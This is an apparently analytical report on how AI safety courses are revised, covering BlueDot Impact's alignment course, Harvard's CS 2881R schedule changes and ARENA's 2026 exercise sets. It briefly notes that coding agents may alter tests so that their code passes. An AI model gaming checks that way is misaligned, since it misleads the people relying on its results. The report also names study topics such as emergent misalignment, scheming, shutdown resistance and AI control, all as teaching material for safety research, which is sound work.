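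Experts disagree, and they have little time for checking introductory courses. A review date on each item lets the maintainer ask them about a few readings at a time. An entry, for an invented example, might look like this:

```
Reading: overview of attacks on chatbots (2023), 25 minutes
Purpose: show how attackers get past a model's safeguards
Replace if: the main attacks no longer work on current models
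Last checked: 10 June, by a robustness researcher
Check again: 10 September, or after a major new attack
```

The date should record when somebody last checked the content, not when the page was last edited, because a maintainer can fix a broken link without checking the argument in the reading. The "replace if" line matters most because it lets a non-expert notice that a reading needs attention. It also separates historical readings, which may stay for years, from those that participants will take as descriptions of current practice.

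### The October round and the topics left out

BlueDot Impact's main target for October was session 2, "What is AI alignment?". It was the only June session whose readings averaged 4 or below, and staff thought its learning objectives were unclear. Some facilitators had also said that the course did not make its focus on catastrophic risks clear enough, and BlueDot agreed and blamed session 2 in particular. The choice was easy because the ratings, facilitator feedback and staff's own judgment all supported changing the same session.

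The revision seems to have influenced at least one participant. In blog notes from December 2024, *Blue Dot AI Alignment Course* (2024), the participant summed up the second week as "Building a case for why we should be worried!" and credited an article by Jones with framing the week, so BlueDot was again relying on its own text.

Choosing what to leave out was harder. BlueDot Impact said that an eight-week, part-time course could not cover everything in a fast-moving field, so for the October round it gave participants a list of research areas the course omitted, with a short introduction to each. The list included agent foundations, which is theoretical work on how powerful AI agents might behave and draws on mathematics, philosophy and computer science. It also included developmental interpretability, which studies how a model's internal structure changes during training, and cooperative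 AI, which deals with harmful interactions between AI systems. Another entry was shard theory, the idea that many drives, each active in certain situations, explain a model's behaviour better than a single goal does.

Agent foundations was unit 8 in BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment (2023)* but had no session of its own in the March 2024 plans, so the October list recorded a decision that was at least seven months old. The list also gave session 5 as the one where participants had studied mechanistic interpretability, which was correct in March. The topic is unit 6 on the course page that BlueDot Impact still has online, so staff probably missed a reference when they inserted the new session.

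People who wanted to keep agent foundations objected on AI safety forums that the course now prepared participants almost entirely for experimental work on current models, the kind done at AI companies. If future systems work differently, or if the hardest problems are conceptual, the field will need people who have at least heard of the theoretical approach. A June facilitator similarly criticized the course's techniques for not helping people understand how to address the fundamental problems of alignment.

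This objection applies more strongly to BlueDot Impact than to a small reading group, because BlueDot describes its courses as the main entry point into the field. Someone who learns the subject from its reading list may assume that an omitted topic is unimportant. Participants' feedback will not correct the omission, because they cannot rate a reading that isn't on the list, and few beginners ask for a topic they have never heard of.

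There is also a good case for BlueDot's decision. A week of abstract theory could leave many beginners wondering why they were studying it, and people who expect advanced AI soon may think that slow theoretical work will arrive too late. When BlueDot Impact interviewed June participants, some wanted less theory and more experimental work, while one asked for a week on agent foundations and singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how models learn. All of them had stayed for the whole learning phase, though, because none of the dropouts BlueDot invited replied.

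Dropping the separate session was reasonable for an eight-week introduction. A short optional course for people who have finished the introduction, which some critics proposed, would teach the theory better than one week that most participants find baffling. BlueDot's explanation is less satisfactory. Limited time explains why something had to be cut, but not why agent foundations was cut while technical governance stayed. A maintainer could address this by recording, for each dropped topic, what replaced it and what would bring it back.

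A list of omitted topics helps little if participants treat it like their other optional reading, which rarely attracted more than 20 of them. A core reading could instead include a paragraph on what the course leaves out and why some researchers think it matters. Participants could read it in a minute and would at least learn that the disagreement exists.

BlueDot's October 2024 list of omitted topics also included model organisms of misalignment, which are models deliberately made misaligned so that they can be studied. A year later, Harvard's AI safety course made applicants reproduce a result on emergent misalignment, which belongs to the same line of research. BlueDot could not have known which omitted topics would become prominent, which is a reason to review the list at every revision.

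BlueDot no longer runs the alignment course. Technical AI Safety took over most of its subject matter after the 2025 rebuild, and people who want to do a project now apply for a separate course. Completion rates for the project course will not be comparable with those from 2024, because everyone on it has chosen to do a project. Some articles BlueDot wrote for the alignment course have outlasted it, and "What is AI alignment?" was still a core reading in AGI Strategy in April 2026. Agent foundations is not among the main topics BlueDot advertises for Technical AI Safety.

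## Rewriting a university course page each year

BlueDot Impact could replace its alignment course with a different one partly because it sets its own calendar and does not have to grade students. University instructors have less freedom. In autumn 2025, Harvard's CS 2881R met for two hours and 45 minutes on 13 Thursdays between 4 September and 4 December. When a topic overran, Barak could not add a week, so he had to move or cut something else.

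Students also commit early. *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* invited applications from Harvard and MIT students more than six weeks before the first lecture. By the start of term, those who got in had to fit their other courses around this one. A new reading might take them an evening, but a new project can clash with deadlines in those other courses.

Grading rules are harder still to change. UC San Diego's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI (Fall 2025)* (2025) bases 40% of the grade on eight homework assignments, 25% on a project, 25% on a final quiz, and 5% each on a reading log and attendance. The instructor could swap a paper in week 6 without breaking any promise, but dropping a homework assignment would mean reallocating its 5%, and students who had counted on those marks could fairly object.

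The instructor may also never teach the course again. In Harvard's 2025 evaluation, one student praised the class but doubted that it would be offered again. If an instructor postpones a fix until the following autumn, someone else may have to make it.

### Changes during the autumn 2025 term

Barak's course page keeps the same address every year, so the address doesn't show which year an undated copy comes from. One copy of the 2025 schedule links to a student's summary of the 18 September lecture. A list of posts from Barak's class gives the summary's date as 27 September, so the copy was almost certainly saved on or after that day.

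The copy describes student experiments for six of the 13 sessions. Five more list the experiment as "to be determined", though one of these adds a rough idea. The session on 16 October has only a title, and the last session is for project presentations. If the copy dates from the end of September, most of the sessions with gaps were still at least a month away, and Barak had time to fill them in. If it dates from December, the gaps were still on the page after the lectures.

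The copy has no experiment for the economics session on 30 October, but students did one and published a write-up on 24 November. The session on 13 November is titled "Emotional Reliance and Persuasion", but the topics listed under it are regulation, standards and audits. Barak probably replaced a policy session and left its description in place.

The best-documented change followed the 25 September lecture on model specifications, which are documents that set out how a model should behave. Students wrote their own in groups, and this took much longer than planned. Barak postponed that week's experiment to the next lecture and skipped some material. He also moved catastrophic risks to 16 October, along with responsible scaling, in which a company strengthens its safeguards as its models become more capable. The student notes in *CS 2881r AI Safety Week 5 Content Policies* partly confirm this,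 as they describe an experiment on model specifications in the same class as a guest lecture by Ziad Reslan of OpenAI. The schedule puts that guest lecture on 2 October but still lists the experiment a week earlier.

It helped that little was planned for 16 October. In a term of fixed length, an instructor can leave one session near the middle loosely planned, so that postponed material can move there without displacing a guest speaker.

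Readings changed late too. In one post that autumn, Barak announced the reading for the next day's lecture. Students disagreed about this in Harvard's evaluation. One complained that Barak changed topics and readings less than a week before class, another was pleased to get papers published that same week, and a third liked that the syllabus was "constantly updated".

The students' complaints about graded work were more consistent. The syllabus did not list the projects at the start of term, and one student had already taken on a team project in another course. Another said that staff announced changes to requirements or deadlines with less than a week to go. In the schedule, assignments and other requirements "will be determined later", which fits this account.

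The ratings weakly support the same conclusion. Course materials averaged 4.41 out of 5, compared with 4.13 across the department, while feedback on students' work averaged 3.59, slightly below the department's 3.68. Only about half of the 65 students answered either question, and "materials" included the website as well as the readings. Still, an instructor could reasonably publish all graded requirements before students register and leave one or two papers per session open until a week beforehand. The open slots should replace other papers, since one student warned that people start skimming when they have more than 150 pages to read.

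### Comparing the 2025 and 2026 lectures

The table compares all 13 sessions from 2025 with seven from 2026. All seven have some evidence besides the schedule. Barak posted students' notes for the first six, and slides are still available from the seventh, a guest lecture on 22 October.

A session counts as kept if its main subject is the same, even under another name, reshaped if the new title adds or replaces a major subject, and new if no 2025 session was mainly about its subject. A 2025 session is "unmatched" if none of the seven 2026 sessions continues it. "LLM" stands for large language model.

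| Autumn 2025 | Autumn 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction (4 September) | Introduction (early September) | Kept |
| Modern LLM Training (11 September) | Modern LLM Training and Inference (17 September) | Reshaped |
| Adversarial Robustness, Jailbreaks, Prompt Injection, Security (18 September) | – | Unmatched |
| Model Specifications & Compliance (25 September) | – | Unmatched |
| Content Policies (2 October) | – | Unmatched |
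| Recursive Self-Improvement (9 October) | Recursive Self-Improvement and AI Trajectories (24 September) | Reshaped |
| Capabilities vs. Safety (16 October) | – | Unmatched |
| Scheming, Reward Hacking & Deception (23 October) | Grading, Reward Hacking, and Alignment (8 October) | Reshaped |
| Economic Impacts of Foundation Models (30 October) | Economics of AI (1 October) | Kept |
| Interpretability (6 November) | – | Unmatched |
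| Emotional Reliance and Persuasion (13 November) | – | Unmatched |
| Military & Surveillance Applications of AI (20 November) | – | Unmatched |
| AI 2035: Possible Futures of AI (4 December) | – | Unmatched |
| – | Cyber Capabilities (10 September) | New |
| – | Open Language Models (22 October) | New |

Of the seven sessions from 2026, two are kept from 2025, three are reshaped and two are new. Eight sessions from 2025, including those on emotional reliance and military uses, have no match among these seven. They may not all have been dropped, because Barak's 2026 schedule has 13 dated sessions and the others may continue some of the eight.

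The 2026 schedule also includes model welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests that people should take into account, which had no session in 2025. That leaves five sessions that could continue subjects from 2025. If each continued a different one of the eight unmatched subjects, three of the eight would have lost their own session. If none did, all eight would have. Both years have 13 sessions, so Barak replaced between three and eight of them, though a dropped subject could still come up within another lecture.

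The counts depend on a few close judgments. For example, Nicholas Carlini gave the 2026 lecture on cyber capabilities and had also been one of two guests from Anthropic at the 2025 session on robustness and security. The 2026 lecture is counted as new because the earlier session was mostly about protecting models from attackers, while cyber capabilities are what models can do to attack or defend other computer systems. Someone who gave more weight to the speaker and the shared background in software security could count the lecture as reshaped, which would lower the minimum number of replaced sessions from three to two.

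By contrast, the economics session kept its subject but changed all its speakers, which can alter what students hear at least as much as a new title does. Ronnie Chatterji, then OpenAI's chief economist, was the listed guest in 2025. Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones, both academic economists, taught the 2026 session. The change matters because one student had complained in 2025 that the course took the AI industry's own safety work "as gospel", and Barak had worried publicly about relying too heavily on OpenAI.

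The lecture on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build better AI, moved from sixth to fourth. Its new title also mentions AI trajectories, and its guests were the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. It may have included some material from the 2025 session on possible futures. The economics lecture moved from ninth to fifth. Barak may have wanted students to think about the pace of AI earlier in the term, or the order may have depended on when the guests were free.

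In 2025, one session paired reward hacking with scheming, in which a model secretly works towards goals of its own. The guests came from Redwood Research and Apollo Research, which both study such behaviour. In 2026, the session paired reward hacking with grading instead, and John Schulman gave the lecture. The 2026 title does not mention scheming, but another session may have covered it.

Guest lecturers also do some of the updating. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a guest lecture for 22 October, included a timeline with models from July and August 2026. Barak got a current lecture without having to do all the research personally. However, a guest may bring a talk written for another audience. Barak said in 2025 that each lecture should fit with what students had seen before, so the course did not rely entirely on guests.

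### What the 2025 staff recommended

After the first round, the head teaching assistant thought the general structure was sound but wanted the final projects to start earlier. Staff had introduced them in early November, with papers due on 3 December. The assistant also wanted staff to share grading rubrics as soon as they set an assignment, enforce the reading a little more, and give clearer guidance on the weekly student experiments. The assistant thought students who presented those experiments deserved extra credit or exemption from the midterm assignment.

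The 2026 lectures show little of this. The economics lecture notes link to experiment code, so the experiments evidently continued, but the link doesn't show whether presenting one earned any credit. A lecture schedule can't settle the questions about projects, rubrics and reading either, because staff could, for example, move the start of the projects to September without changing any lecture dates. An outsider would need the assignment sheets and the dates students received them.

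In 2025, students had to use Slack for messages, Perusall for readings, Google Forms for submissions and a separate website for the syllabus. One student pointed out that nothing was on Canvas, Harvard's usual course platform. Barak's 2026 page links to Canvas, which may not have replaced the other tools but at least gave registered students a familiar place to look.

Some knowledge of the course also carried over through its people. Chooi, Siwek and Wang wrote the notes on the opening lecture as students in 2025, and Natalia Siwek returned as a teaching fellow in 2026. A former student knows things that the old syllabus does not record, such as whether a project was badly timed. If Barak stopped teaching the course, a former student on the staff would be a great help to the next instructor.

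Assignments may need more revision than lectures. For the 2025 midterm, students recreated a result from one of five papers and added a small twist, such as testing it on a different model. Staff liked this format because recreating a published figure takes real work but is easy to check. The twist kept students from simply running an AI coding agent on the original code. The head teaching assistant already suspected that better tools might eventually make even this assignment too easy.

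Kästner (2026), in *How I changed teaching after AI managed to do all my homework assignments*, describes a Carnegie Mellon course on building software around machine learning models. Its learning goals had barely changed and its topics had shifted with the technology, but by September 2026 Kästner had redesigned most of the assessments. They now test understanding through exams, a video demonstration and conversations with teaching assistants instead of work done at home. A course like this might look almost unchanged to someone comparing only its lecture titles.

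In 2025, CS 2881R encouraged students to use AI on assignments and expected more of them as a result. Staff therefore have to reassess each year what a student can produce in an afternoon, even for topics they keep. The simplest check is to give last year's assignment to a current AI agent before term and see how much is left for the student to do.

### How other course pages show dates and changes

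Some course pages don't make clear which year they describe. Roth's page for the University of Pennsylvania course gives the dates as 25 August to 7 December without a year, so readers have to infer it from the weekdays. The class meets on Tuesdays and Thursdays, and 25 August was a Tuesday in 2026 but a Monday in 2025, so the page almost certainly describes 2026. The page does give publication years for the readings, which makes their age easy to see. Roth groups the readings by topic rather than class date, so a reading can move to another week without any edit to the list. However, outsiders can't tell from the list which papers the class had reached by October.

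Fields Academy's *Mathematics for AI Safety*, a graduate course shared between universities for 2026–27, has numbered weeks. Week 8 covers how weaker evaluators can supervise stronger AI systems, and week 10 covers agency and decision theory. The numbering makes the schedule easier to reuse at a university whose term starts on a different date. The organisers also link to notes by Barak, Grosse and Levine instead of writing everything themselves, which saves work but leaves the course dependent on other people's revisions. Barak's 2026 notes have the term in their titles, so organisers of other courses can check that they are linking to the right year's notes.

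UC San Diego's course is easier to date because its title and web address both include the term, and its schedule gives a date for each class. A new version can have its own address, which leaves the 2025 page intact. Harvard's archive of its 2025 schedule serves the same purpose. Either method lets readers compare years, as long as the old pages stay online.

A page can also have the right year and almost no content. In *AI Safety*, Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko and Geiping (2026) announced a course at the University of Tübingen from 13 April to 20 July 2026. They gave the room and meeting times, but said that more details and a link to the full course page would follow. This is enough for a student planning a timetable in March, but someone assessing the course in December should look for the full page before concluding that there was no public syllabus.

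Changes to a course page are harder to find than its dates. Dated updates at the top of the page help, but a note in the schedule itself is more useful. In a UT Austin schedule for a computer science course outside AI safety, the topic of measuring performance is marked "moved to Oct 13" under 8 October 2026, and the entry for 13 October includes measuring a speedup. A student who missed both classes can see what happened, and so can next year's instructor. If Barak's 2025 schedule had included a similar note under 25 September, readers could have traced the experiment without a blog post and a set of student notes.

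### What a course page cannot tell an outsider

Even an accurate page with a date on it mainly records what was planned. For the opening lecture in 2025, the schedule listed an experiment on "emerging alignment", in which students would train one model on the answers of another that had a good persona. Barak later described the experiment in that lecture as one on generalisations of emergent misalignment, the harmful version of the effect. The schedule put the project presentations on 4 December, but the head teaching assistant recalled students bringing their posters to class on 10 December. These differences didn't harm students, but anyone who cited the schedule as a record of the course would get both details wrong.

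Omissions are harder to detect than changes. Barak skipped some material on 25 September, but the schedule doesn't show what he skipped. A reading list also doesn't show how much of it students read, which is a serious gap for a course that enforced its reading only lightly.

Recordings and notes capture only part of a class. Harvard's static camera could miss the whiteboard or the discussion, and students note only what seems worth including. For an important session, such as one another university wants to copy, it is worth checking the schedule against the slides and at least one attendee's account. It also helps to ask the instructor what the class ran out of time for, since that is what these sources are least likely to show.

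## Adding to and correcting a shared set of exercises

Participants cannot get past an exercise whose code no longer runs, whereas a small error in a course schedule rarely stops anyone from learning. ARENA's curriculum consists mostly of coding exercises, and many of the people who use them have no teaching assistant to ask.

### What has to change together

To replace a reading, a maintainer edits one line of the session plan and perhaps a discussion question. A programming exercise has more parts: an explanation of the idea, code with a gap for the participant to fill, a test that checks the participant's answer, and a solution. If a maintainer changes one of these, the others usually have to change too.

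Take an invented example that uses a technique ARENA teaches. As a language model processes a sentence, its layers produce activations, long lists of numbers that represent the text so far. Participants collect activations for true statements and for false ones, then subtract one average from the other. The result, v, is a direction that roughly separates true from false. In the next exercise they steer the model, which means adding a multiple of v to its activations h while it runs:

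h′ = h + αv

Suppose v has length 5 and the exercise sets α to 2, so the activations move by 10. A maintainer notices that other sets use directions of length 1, and changes the solution to match:

```
- return v
+ return v / v.norm()
```

The old test now fails on the new solution, which the maintainer will notice at once. The problem in the steering exercise is harder to notice. With α still at 2, the activations move only a fifth as far as before, so the code runs without an error but the model's answers hardly change, instead of showing the clear effect described in the text. A participant could lose an hour looking for a mistake in their code that isn't there. The maintainer has to update the instructions and the test, raise α to 10, and rerun everything up to the last plot.

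Exercises also break even when nobody has edited them, for example when a company withdraws the model that an experiment calls over the internet. A maintainer has to run the exercises regularly to find such faults, because rereading the text won't reveal them.

### How McDougall makes an exercise set

McDougall, who founded ARENA and now does interpretability research at Google DeepMind, wrote or assembled much of ARENA's material. He prefers subjects that researchers are actively working on, except where an exercise set only lays groundwork. A good set should also teach theory and a coding skill without needing much computing power. In the set on function vectors, for example, participants learn how a pattern of activations can make a model perform a task such as giving antonyms. They also learn to use nnsight, a library for reading and changing a model's activations.

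McDougall decided against causal tracing, a method for finding which activations matter for a model's output. Its ideas had been influential, but it was no longer a particularly active area. He also thought participants would find it unsatisfying, because it requires carefully following an exact algorithm and contains few ideas of its own. The obvious model to practise on was a small bracket-sequence classifier that Redwood Research had studied, but Redwood's write-up was very long and much of it applied only to that model.

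Choosing active areas keeps the exercises relevant, but it also commits ARENA to more maintenance, since next year's results may replace this year's.

Once McDougall has a subject, he looks for existing code to build on. For superposition, the way a model can store more concepts than it has neurons, he began with a notebook (a document that mixes text with runnable code) that Anthropic had published. For function vectors, he worked mostly from the paper but could ask some of its authors questions.

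He then replicates the main results in his own notebook, writing explanations to himself and dividing the code into small, heavily annotated functions as he goes. In three cases he describes, most of this replication took one intense weekend. That understates the full time needed to make a set, because he had already taught one of the three results at an earlier bootcamp and had learned about another while building a tool to visualise it.

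Finally, he turns the notebook into exercises, with his own difficulties as a guide:

- If he got stuck somewhere, that point often becomes a hint.
- A diagram he drew to clear up his own confusion about function vectors went into the finished set.
- Path patching, which tests how one part of a model affects another, had several complicated variants, so he put the simplest first.
- In Anthropic's notebook, an important calculation was inside a plotting function, and he moved it out to make a separate exercise.

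Each section starts with a few learning objectives and, where possible, ends with a plot or model output, because participants find that more satisfying than passing a test. A team that uses this method should keep the original working notebook. A later maintainer who has only the finished exercises won't know which step the author found hard, and may simplify the wrong one.

### The early 2026 release

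At the end of February 2026, about three weeks after ARENA's seventh round, McDougall released eight exercise sets, each with one to two days of work. ARENA called this its "biggest ever expansion". Three sets belong to the interpretability chapter, and the other five make up a new chapter on alignment science, which uses experiments to find out whether and why models misbehave. Three of those five draw directly on Anthropic's alignment science blog.

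| Exercise set | What participants do |
|---|---|
| 1.3.1 Linear probes | Replicate work on how models represent true and false statements, and on detecting deception from activations |
| 1.3.4 Activation oracles | Use one model to interpret another's activations, and to find differences between models |
| 1.4.2 Attribution graphs | Build a map of how a model's internal features lead to its output, then use a ready-made library for the same job |
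| 4.1 Emergent misalignment | Study small models that became broadly harmful after narrow training |
| 4.2 Science of misalignment | Test whether apparent misbehaviour, such as resisting shutdown, has a more innocent explanation |
| 4.3 Reasoning model interpretability | Find which steps in a model's written reasoning affected its answer |
| 4.4 LLM psychology and persona vectors | Find directions in a model's activations that correspond to personas, and use them to change its behaviour |
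| 4.5 Investigator agents | Build an AI agent that plays the user and tries to draw harmful responses out of another model |

McDougall also reorganised some older material on sparse autoencoders, tools for breaking activations down into features that people can interpret. In October 2024, he reported in *Intro to Superposition and Sparse Autoencoders Colab* that he had expanded these exercises into two sets, a theoretical one on superposition and a much larger one on the autoencoders. By 2026 the larger set was too long, so he kept the exercises on individual autoencoders in one set and moved those on how their features connect into the set on attribution graphs. Someone who wants only the basics can now stop at a natural point, and a maintainer can revise the newer circuit material without touching the rest.

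McDougall first put the new material on a separate branch called "alignment-science", and planned to merge it into the main version on Sunday 1 March. People who wanted the exercises early could use the branch, while everyone else kept the existing version. The eight sets contain 8 to 16 days of work, so nobody could have tried everything between the announcement and the planned merge, which was less than a week later. ARENA had a better chance to find problems in the 12 weeks between the planned merge and its next round, which began on 25 May.

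The release came with a new website. It has a planner that turns a learner's preferences into a daily timetable, and a sidebar where learners can ask a language model about the exercises or download them to use with another model. ARENA left its old pages online so that existing links would still work, but decided to stop updating them, so anyone who follows an old link may find a mistake that ARENA has fixed on the new site.

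### From a paper to an exercise set

The exercise set on emergent misalignment shows how long the process can take. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues say they discovered the effect by coincidence. After they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of insecure code, it gave misaligned answers on other subjects. When they asked whether it was aligned with human values, it answered "No". Evans (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, dates the paper to February 2025 and reports a stronger effect in the newer GPT-4.1.

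GPT-4o is a poor choice for an exercise about a model's internals because OpenAI does not let outsiders inspect its activations. Smaller open models avoid this problem. During the project week of ARENA's fifth round, Tennant, Timm and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment in such models, using dangerous medical advice as training data instead of code (*Emergent Misalignment & Realignment*). One of the colleagues, David Quarel, is now ARENA's head teaching assistant.

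McDougall based the exercises mainly on separate work by Soligo and Turner, who trained a group of small models to show the same behaviour. Related experiments in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* suggest why the behaviour appears. A model can learn to misbehave only on the narrow task, but general misbehaviour was a more stable and efficient solution.

In the ARENA set, participants work with models of this kind and write autoraters, language models that score other models' answers. They also practise steering and look for patterns in the activations. In one exercise, they have to work out from the model's internals why a steering experiment failed. Several of these skills come up again in later sets.

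The set appeared about a year after the original paper was published, and the first London participants used it about sixteen months after publication. Barak's application task at Harvard drew on the same research within about six months of the paper, but such a task needs little more than a paper and some instructions. ARENA also had to write the explanations, hints, tests and solutions that a learner without a teacher needs.

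Soligo (2025) lists several follow-up studies in slides from that November, including work on inoculation prompting, in which researchers instruct a model to misbehave during training so that it behaves better afterwards. An exercise on this would be fairly easy to add if the set doesn't already have one. A maintainer would need to train two versions of a model, one with the instruction and one without, but could compare them with the autorater that participants have already built.

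### Why independent sets are cheaper to maintain

McDougall recommends building a transformer from scratch before trying any of the eight sets. An introduction to interpretability also helps with some of them, but otherwise learners can take the sets in any order.

Because the eight sets are independent, a maintainer who changes one usually needs to recheck only that one. If each set built on all the earlier ones, a change to one would mean rechecking 3.5 others on average, from seven for the first set to none for the last. ARENA could also drop the set on personas if researchers lost interest in the subject, and use the day for something else. A change to the transformer exercises, however, could affect all eight sets.

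Exercise sets that learners can do in any order may still depend on the same models, datasets or functions. For example, the activation oracles set loads the same misaligned models as the emergent misalignment set, so both would break if those models went offline. A list of these shared dependencies would help a maintainer see such problems in advance.

The order of exercises within a set still matters. The set on personas starts with the "assistant axis", a direction that separates assistant-like personas from more fantastical ones, then moves on to vectors for specific personas. Researchers published these ideas in the opposite order, but the exercises on specific personas are more complicated and build on the others. Rearranging the set by publication date would make it harder to follow.

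ARENA tells applicants that they must attend every week except the optional first one because its material is interconnected. This requirement is compatible with the looser design of the new sets, because most of the later work depends on the early transformer exercises.

The new website also saves work, because its pages come directly from the exercise files in the repository. A maintainer who corrects a hint there doesn't have to correct a second copy for the site. Descriptions that staff copy by hand can end up wrong or out of date. In its report on the seventh round, ARENA called one of the new sets "LLM Psychology & Thought Anchors", although the *Thought Anchors* paper belongs to the set on reasoning models. In its call for the autumn round, published more than three months after the planned merge, ARENA still described its main website as "soon to be updated" with the new material.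 Neither slip does much harm, but a similar mismatch between an exercise and its solution could waste an afternoon for every participant. The drawback of a shared source is that a new mistake spreads to the website as easily as a correction.

### The first round with the new exercises

ARENA first taught the new sets in its eighth round, from 25 May to 26 June 2026. By then it had also added exercises on AI control by James Hindmarch, who leads the programme, and material by Quarel on reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which trains a model on tasks whose answers a program can check.

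The timetable was still five weeks long, as in January, so participants could not have completed all the new material along with the old. They liked the alignment science and control exercises, but some of the alignment science sets took too long for a single day. McDougall had designed them for one to two days, so the problem was at least partly due to the timetable. ARENA could mark a one-day route through each set and make the remaining exercises optional.

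Several participants found interpretability week more intense than the rest of the course, and some reported getting through only about half of the material. Participants in both 2026 rounds rated their confidence out of 10 before and after the course, and estimated how long they would have taken to learn the same content alone. The table uses ARENA's averages.

| Topic | Rise in confidence, January round | Rise in confidence, May round | Self-study estimate, January round | Self-study estimate, May round |
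|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network basics | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.6 weeks | 2.6 weeks |
| Interpretability | 3.3 | 2.6 | 3.2 weeks | 2.4 weeks |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 weeks | 3.3 weeks |
| Model evaluations | 3.4 | 3.6 | 1.6 weeks | 1.3 weeks |

Interpretability is the only topic where confidence clearly rose less in May than in January, and both groups started from the same average of 3.7. ARENA may have put too much into the interpretability week. The evidence is weak because there were only 29 participants in January and 26 in May, they rated themselves, and the May group had more academics and fewer professional software engineers. Still, combined with the complaints about pace, it is a good enough reason to trim the week before adding anything.

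Participants often found the evaluation exercises less polished than those from earlier weeks, and had less immediate feedback on whether their work was on track. Too little testing may be part of the reason, as O'Rourke and McDougall suspected of the weaker chapters in 2023. Another reason is probably that a program can easily check whether a participant has built a transformer correctly, but not whether an evaluation the participant invented is any good. Some participants wanted to know what separates a strong evaluation from a weak one. ARENA could give participants a few flawed examples to correct, with worked answers, before they design their own.

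### Do learners with AI agents still need these exercises?

A learner can now give a research paper to an AI coding agent, ask for a working replication, and question the agent about every step. If that teaches as much as an exercise set, much of the work ARENA's maintainers do is unnecessary.

McDougall accepts part of this. ARENA used to advise people to do the exercises without an AI coding assistant so they would understand details such as the matrix multiplications inside a transformer. He now leans towards recommending that more people use language models to work faster and complete only the exercises that seem worthwhile. But he argues that the maintained material still offers tested code, a sensible teaching order, an explanation of how each topic fits into the field, and practice at noticing when an experiment has gone wrong.

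Tested code is becoming less of an advantage as agents get better at fixing outdated libraries and broken imports. But code can run without errors and still give the wrong result, so a checked solution gives learners a useful comparison even when an agent writes all the code. Someone at ARENA must keep running that solution to keep it current.

An agent can suggest a teaching order too, but a beginner can't easily tell whether it has left out something important. ARENA's staff can watch where people get stuck, and they collect a two-minute feedback form from each participant every day. An agent that helps one person with one paper has no such experience. The argument from context is weaker, because language models are good at explaining how a paper relates to other work, at least when the work isn't too recent.

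McDougall's best argument is about failed experiments. Agents are good at producing a decent first version of an experiment and its tests, but on later attempts they may change the tests so that the code passes. A learner who has only seen experiments succeed may not notice. The failed steering experiment in the emergent misalignment set gives participants practice at noticing, but only if they think about it before asking an agent for the answer.

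Some work is also worth doing yourself even if an agent could do it in minutes. One participant in the May round felt they had learned months of material in the few hours they spent building GPT-2, an early language model. They would probably have learned much less from reading the same code written by an agent. A maintainer shouldn't drop an exercise just because an agent can solve it.

None of this is direct evidence that people learn more from ARENA's exercises than from a paper and an agent. Participants' estimates of how long it would take to learn ARENA's content without supervision rose slightly between the two rounds, from about 9.4 weeks in total to 9.6, but these estimates reflect the value of the bootcamp more than that of the exercises. One participant thought the bootcamp's main benefit was structure and motivation, not faster learning. The estimates do suggest that the objection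 is stronger for some topics than for others. Participants felt they could have picked up much of the evaluation material independently, and estimated that learning it alone would have taken 1.3 weeks.

ARENA could test this more directly by giving two groups the same paper and the same agent, but giving the exercises to only one group. After two days, both groups would look for the fault in an experiment they had not seen. With fewer than 30 participants in a round, the test would detect only a large difference, but it would take a large difference to justify maintaining the exercises.

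Until someone runs such a test, the exercises most worth maintaining are probably those that have a checked result, contain a deliberate failure to diagnose, or build basic understanding. The routine code around them is more suitable for an agent to write. Participants also seem to want help with this change, since agentic coding workflows were among the new topics they requested most often.

### Who maintains the exercises now

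After the February release, McDougall did not plan to write more sets in the short to medium term, but he hoped someone else would write one on training model organisms of misalignment. Participants in the May round also asked for material on this subject. The call for the autumn round doesn't list a separate set on it. The call does include evaluation case studies and "pragmatic interpretability", which ARENA had planned to add after the January round.

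McDougall still helped to teach in May, but Quarel and Hindmarch are the only people known to have written new material since March. Because they also teach, they can see which exercises confuse participants, but running a bootcamp leaves them less time to write. People who want to try out material or suggest additions can contact Hindmarch, and independent learners can make suggestions in an ARENA Slack channel.

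After the seventh round, ARENA hoped to hire a full-time content developer during 2026. None of the staff it named for the eighth round had that role, and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours listed no open jobs at ARENA in June. ARENA may have hired someone later or without advertising there. If it didn't, people with other jobs have had to regularly test and repair a much larger collection.

The choice of authors also affects which subjects newcomers can study. In 2023, O'Rourke and McDougall thought interpretability took up too much of the course, and planned to give more attention to adversarial training and scalable oversight. They suspected interpretability was popular with new researchers partly because programmes like ARENA had produced so much teaching material for it. Three years later, red teaming and scalable oversight were still among the topics participants requested most.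 The new set on investigator agents covers some red teaming, but three of the other new sets are on interpretability, McDougall's own field. To fill the gap on scalable oversight, ARENA will probably have to find an author who works on it.

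## Recording changes, keeping old versions and managing copies

When ARENA corrects material on its website, a local copy keeps the error until someone who runs that copy hears about the correction and copies it across. A facilitator who printed a session plan last week has the same problem on a smaller scale.

These people need to know what changed, when and why, and whether they have to do anything about it, which varies from reader to reader. Someone who starts next month can use the new version, while someone who teaches tomorrow needs to know whether the old reading contains an error or is only less current than the new one.

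### Why a log of edits is not enough

Software can record what changed and when without help from the maintainers. Open Casebook's *Change history* (2026) is such a record for a course book on AI. Under 26 May 2026 it lists five items, each a title after the word "Added", including Ethan Mollick's guide to prompting and an article called "The Gell-Mann Amnesia Trap". An instructor who has borrowed the book cannot tell from the list whether students must read the guide, whether it replaces something else, or why the editors added it.

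A Git commit message can give a reason, but it usually explains one edit to other maintainers. If a maintainer swaps a 35-minute reading for a 50-minute one, Git shows two changed lines. Someone who knows the course has to add that participants now need another 15 minutes to prepare, and that cohorts meeting this week should stay with the old text. A language model can draft the changelog entry from the changed lines and would probably include the extra 15 minutes, but somebody would have to tell it that six cohorts are due to discuss the reading on Thursday.

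### How course teams tell readers about changes

The post about BlueDot's June 2024 round is strongest in explaining why the course changed. For each main change, such as the extra session, BlueDot Impact described the problem that staff had noticed in March. It also said it planned no other large changes, which helped facilitators from the March round judge how much they had to relearn.

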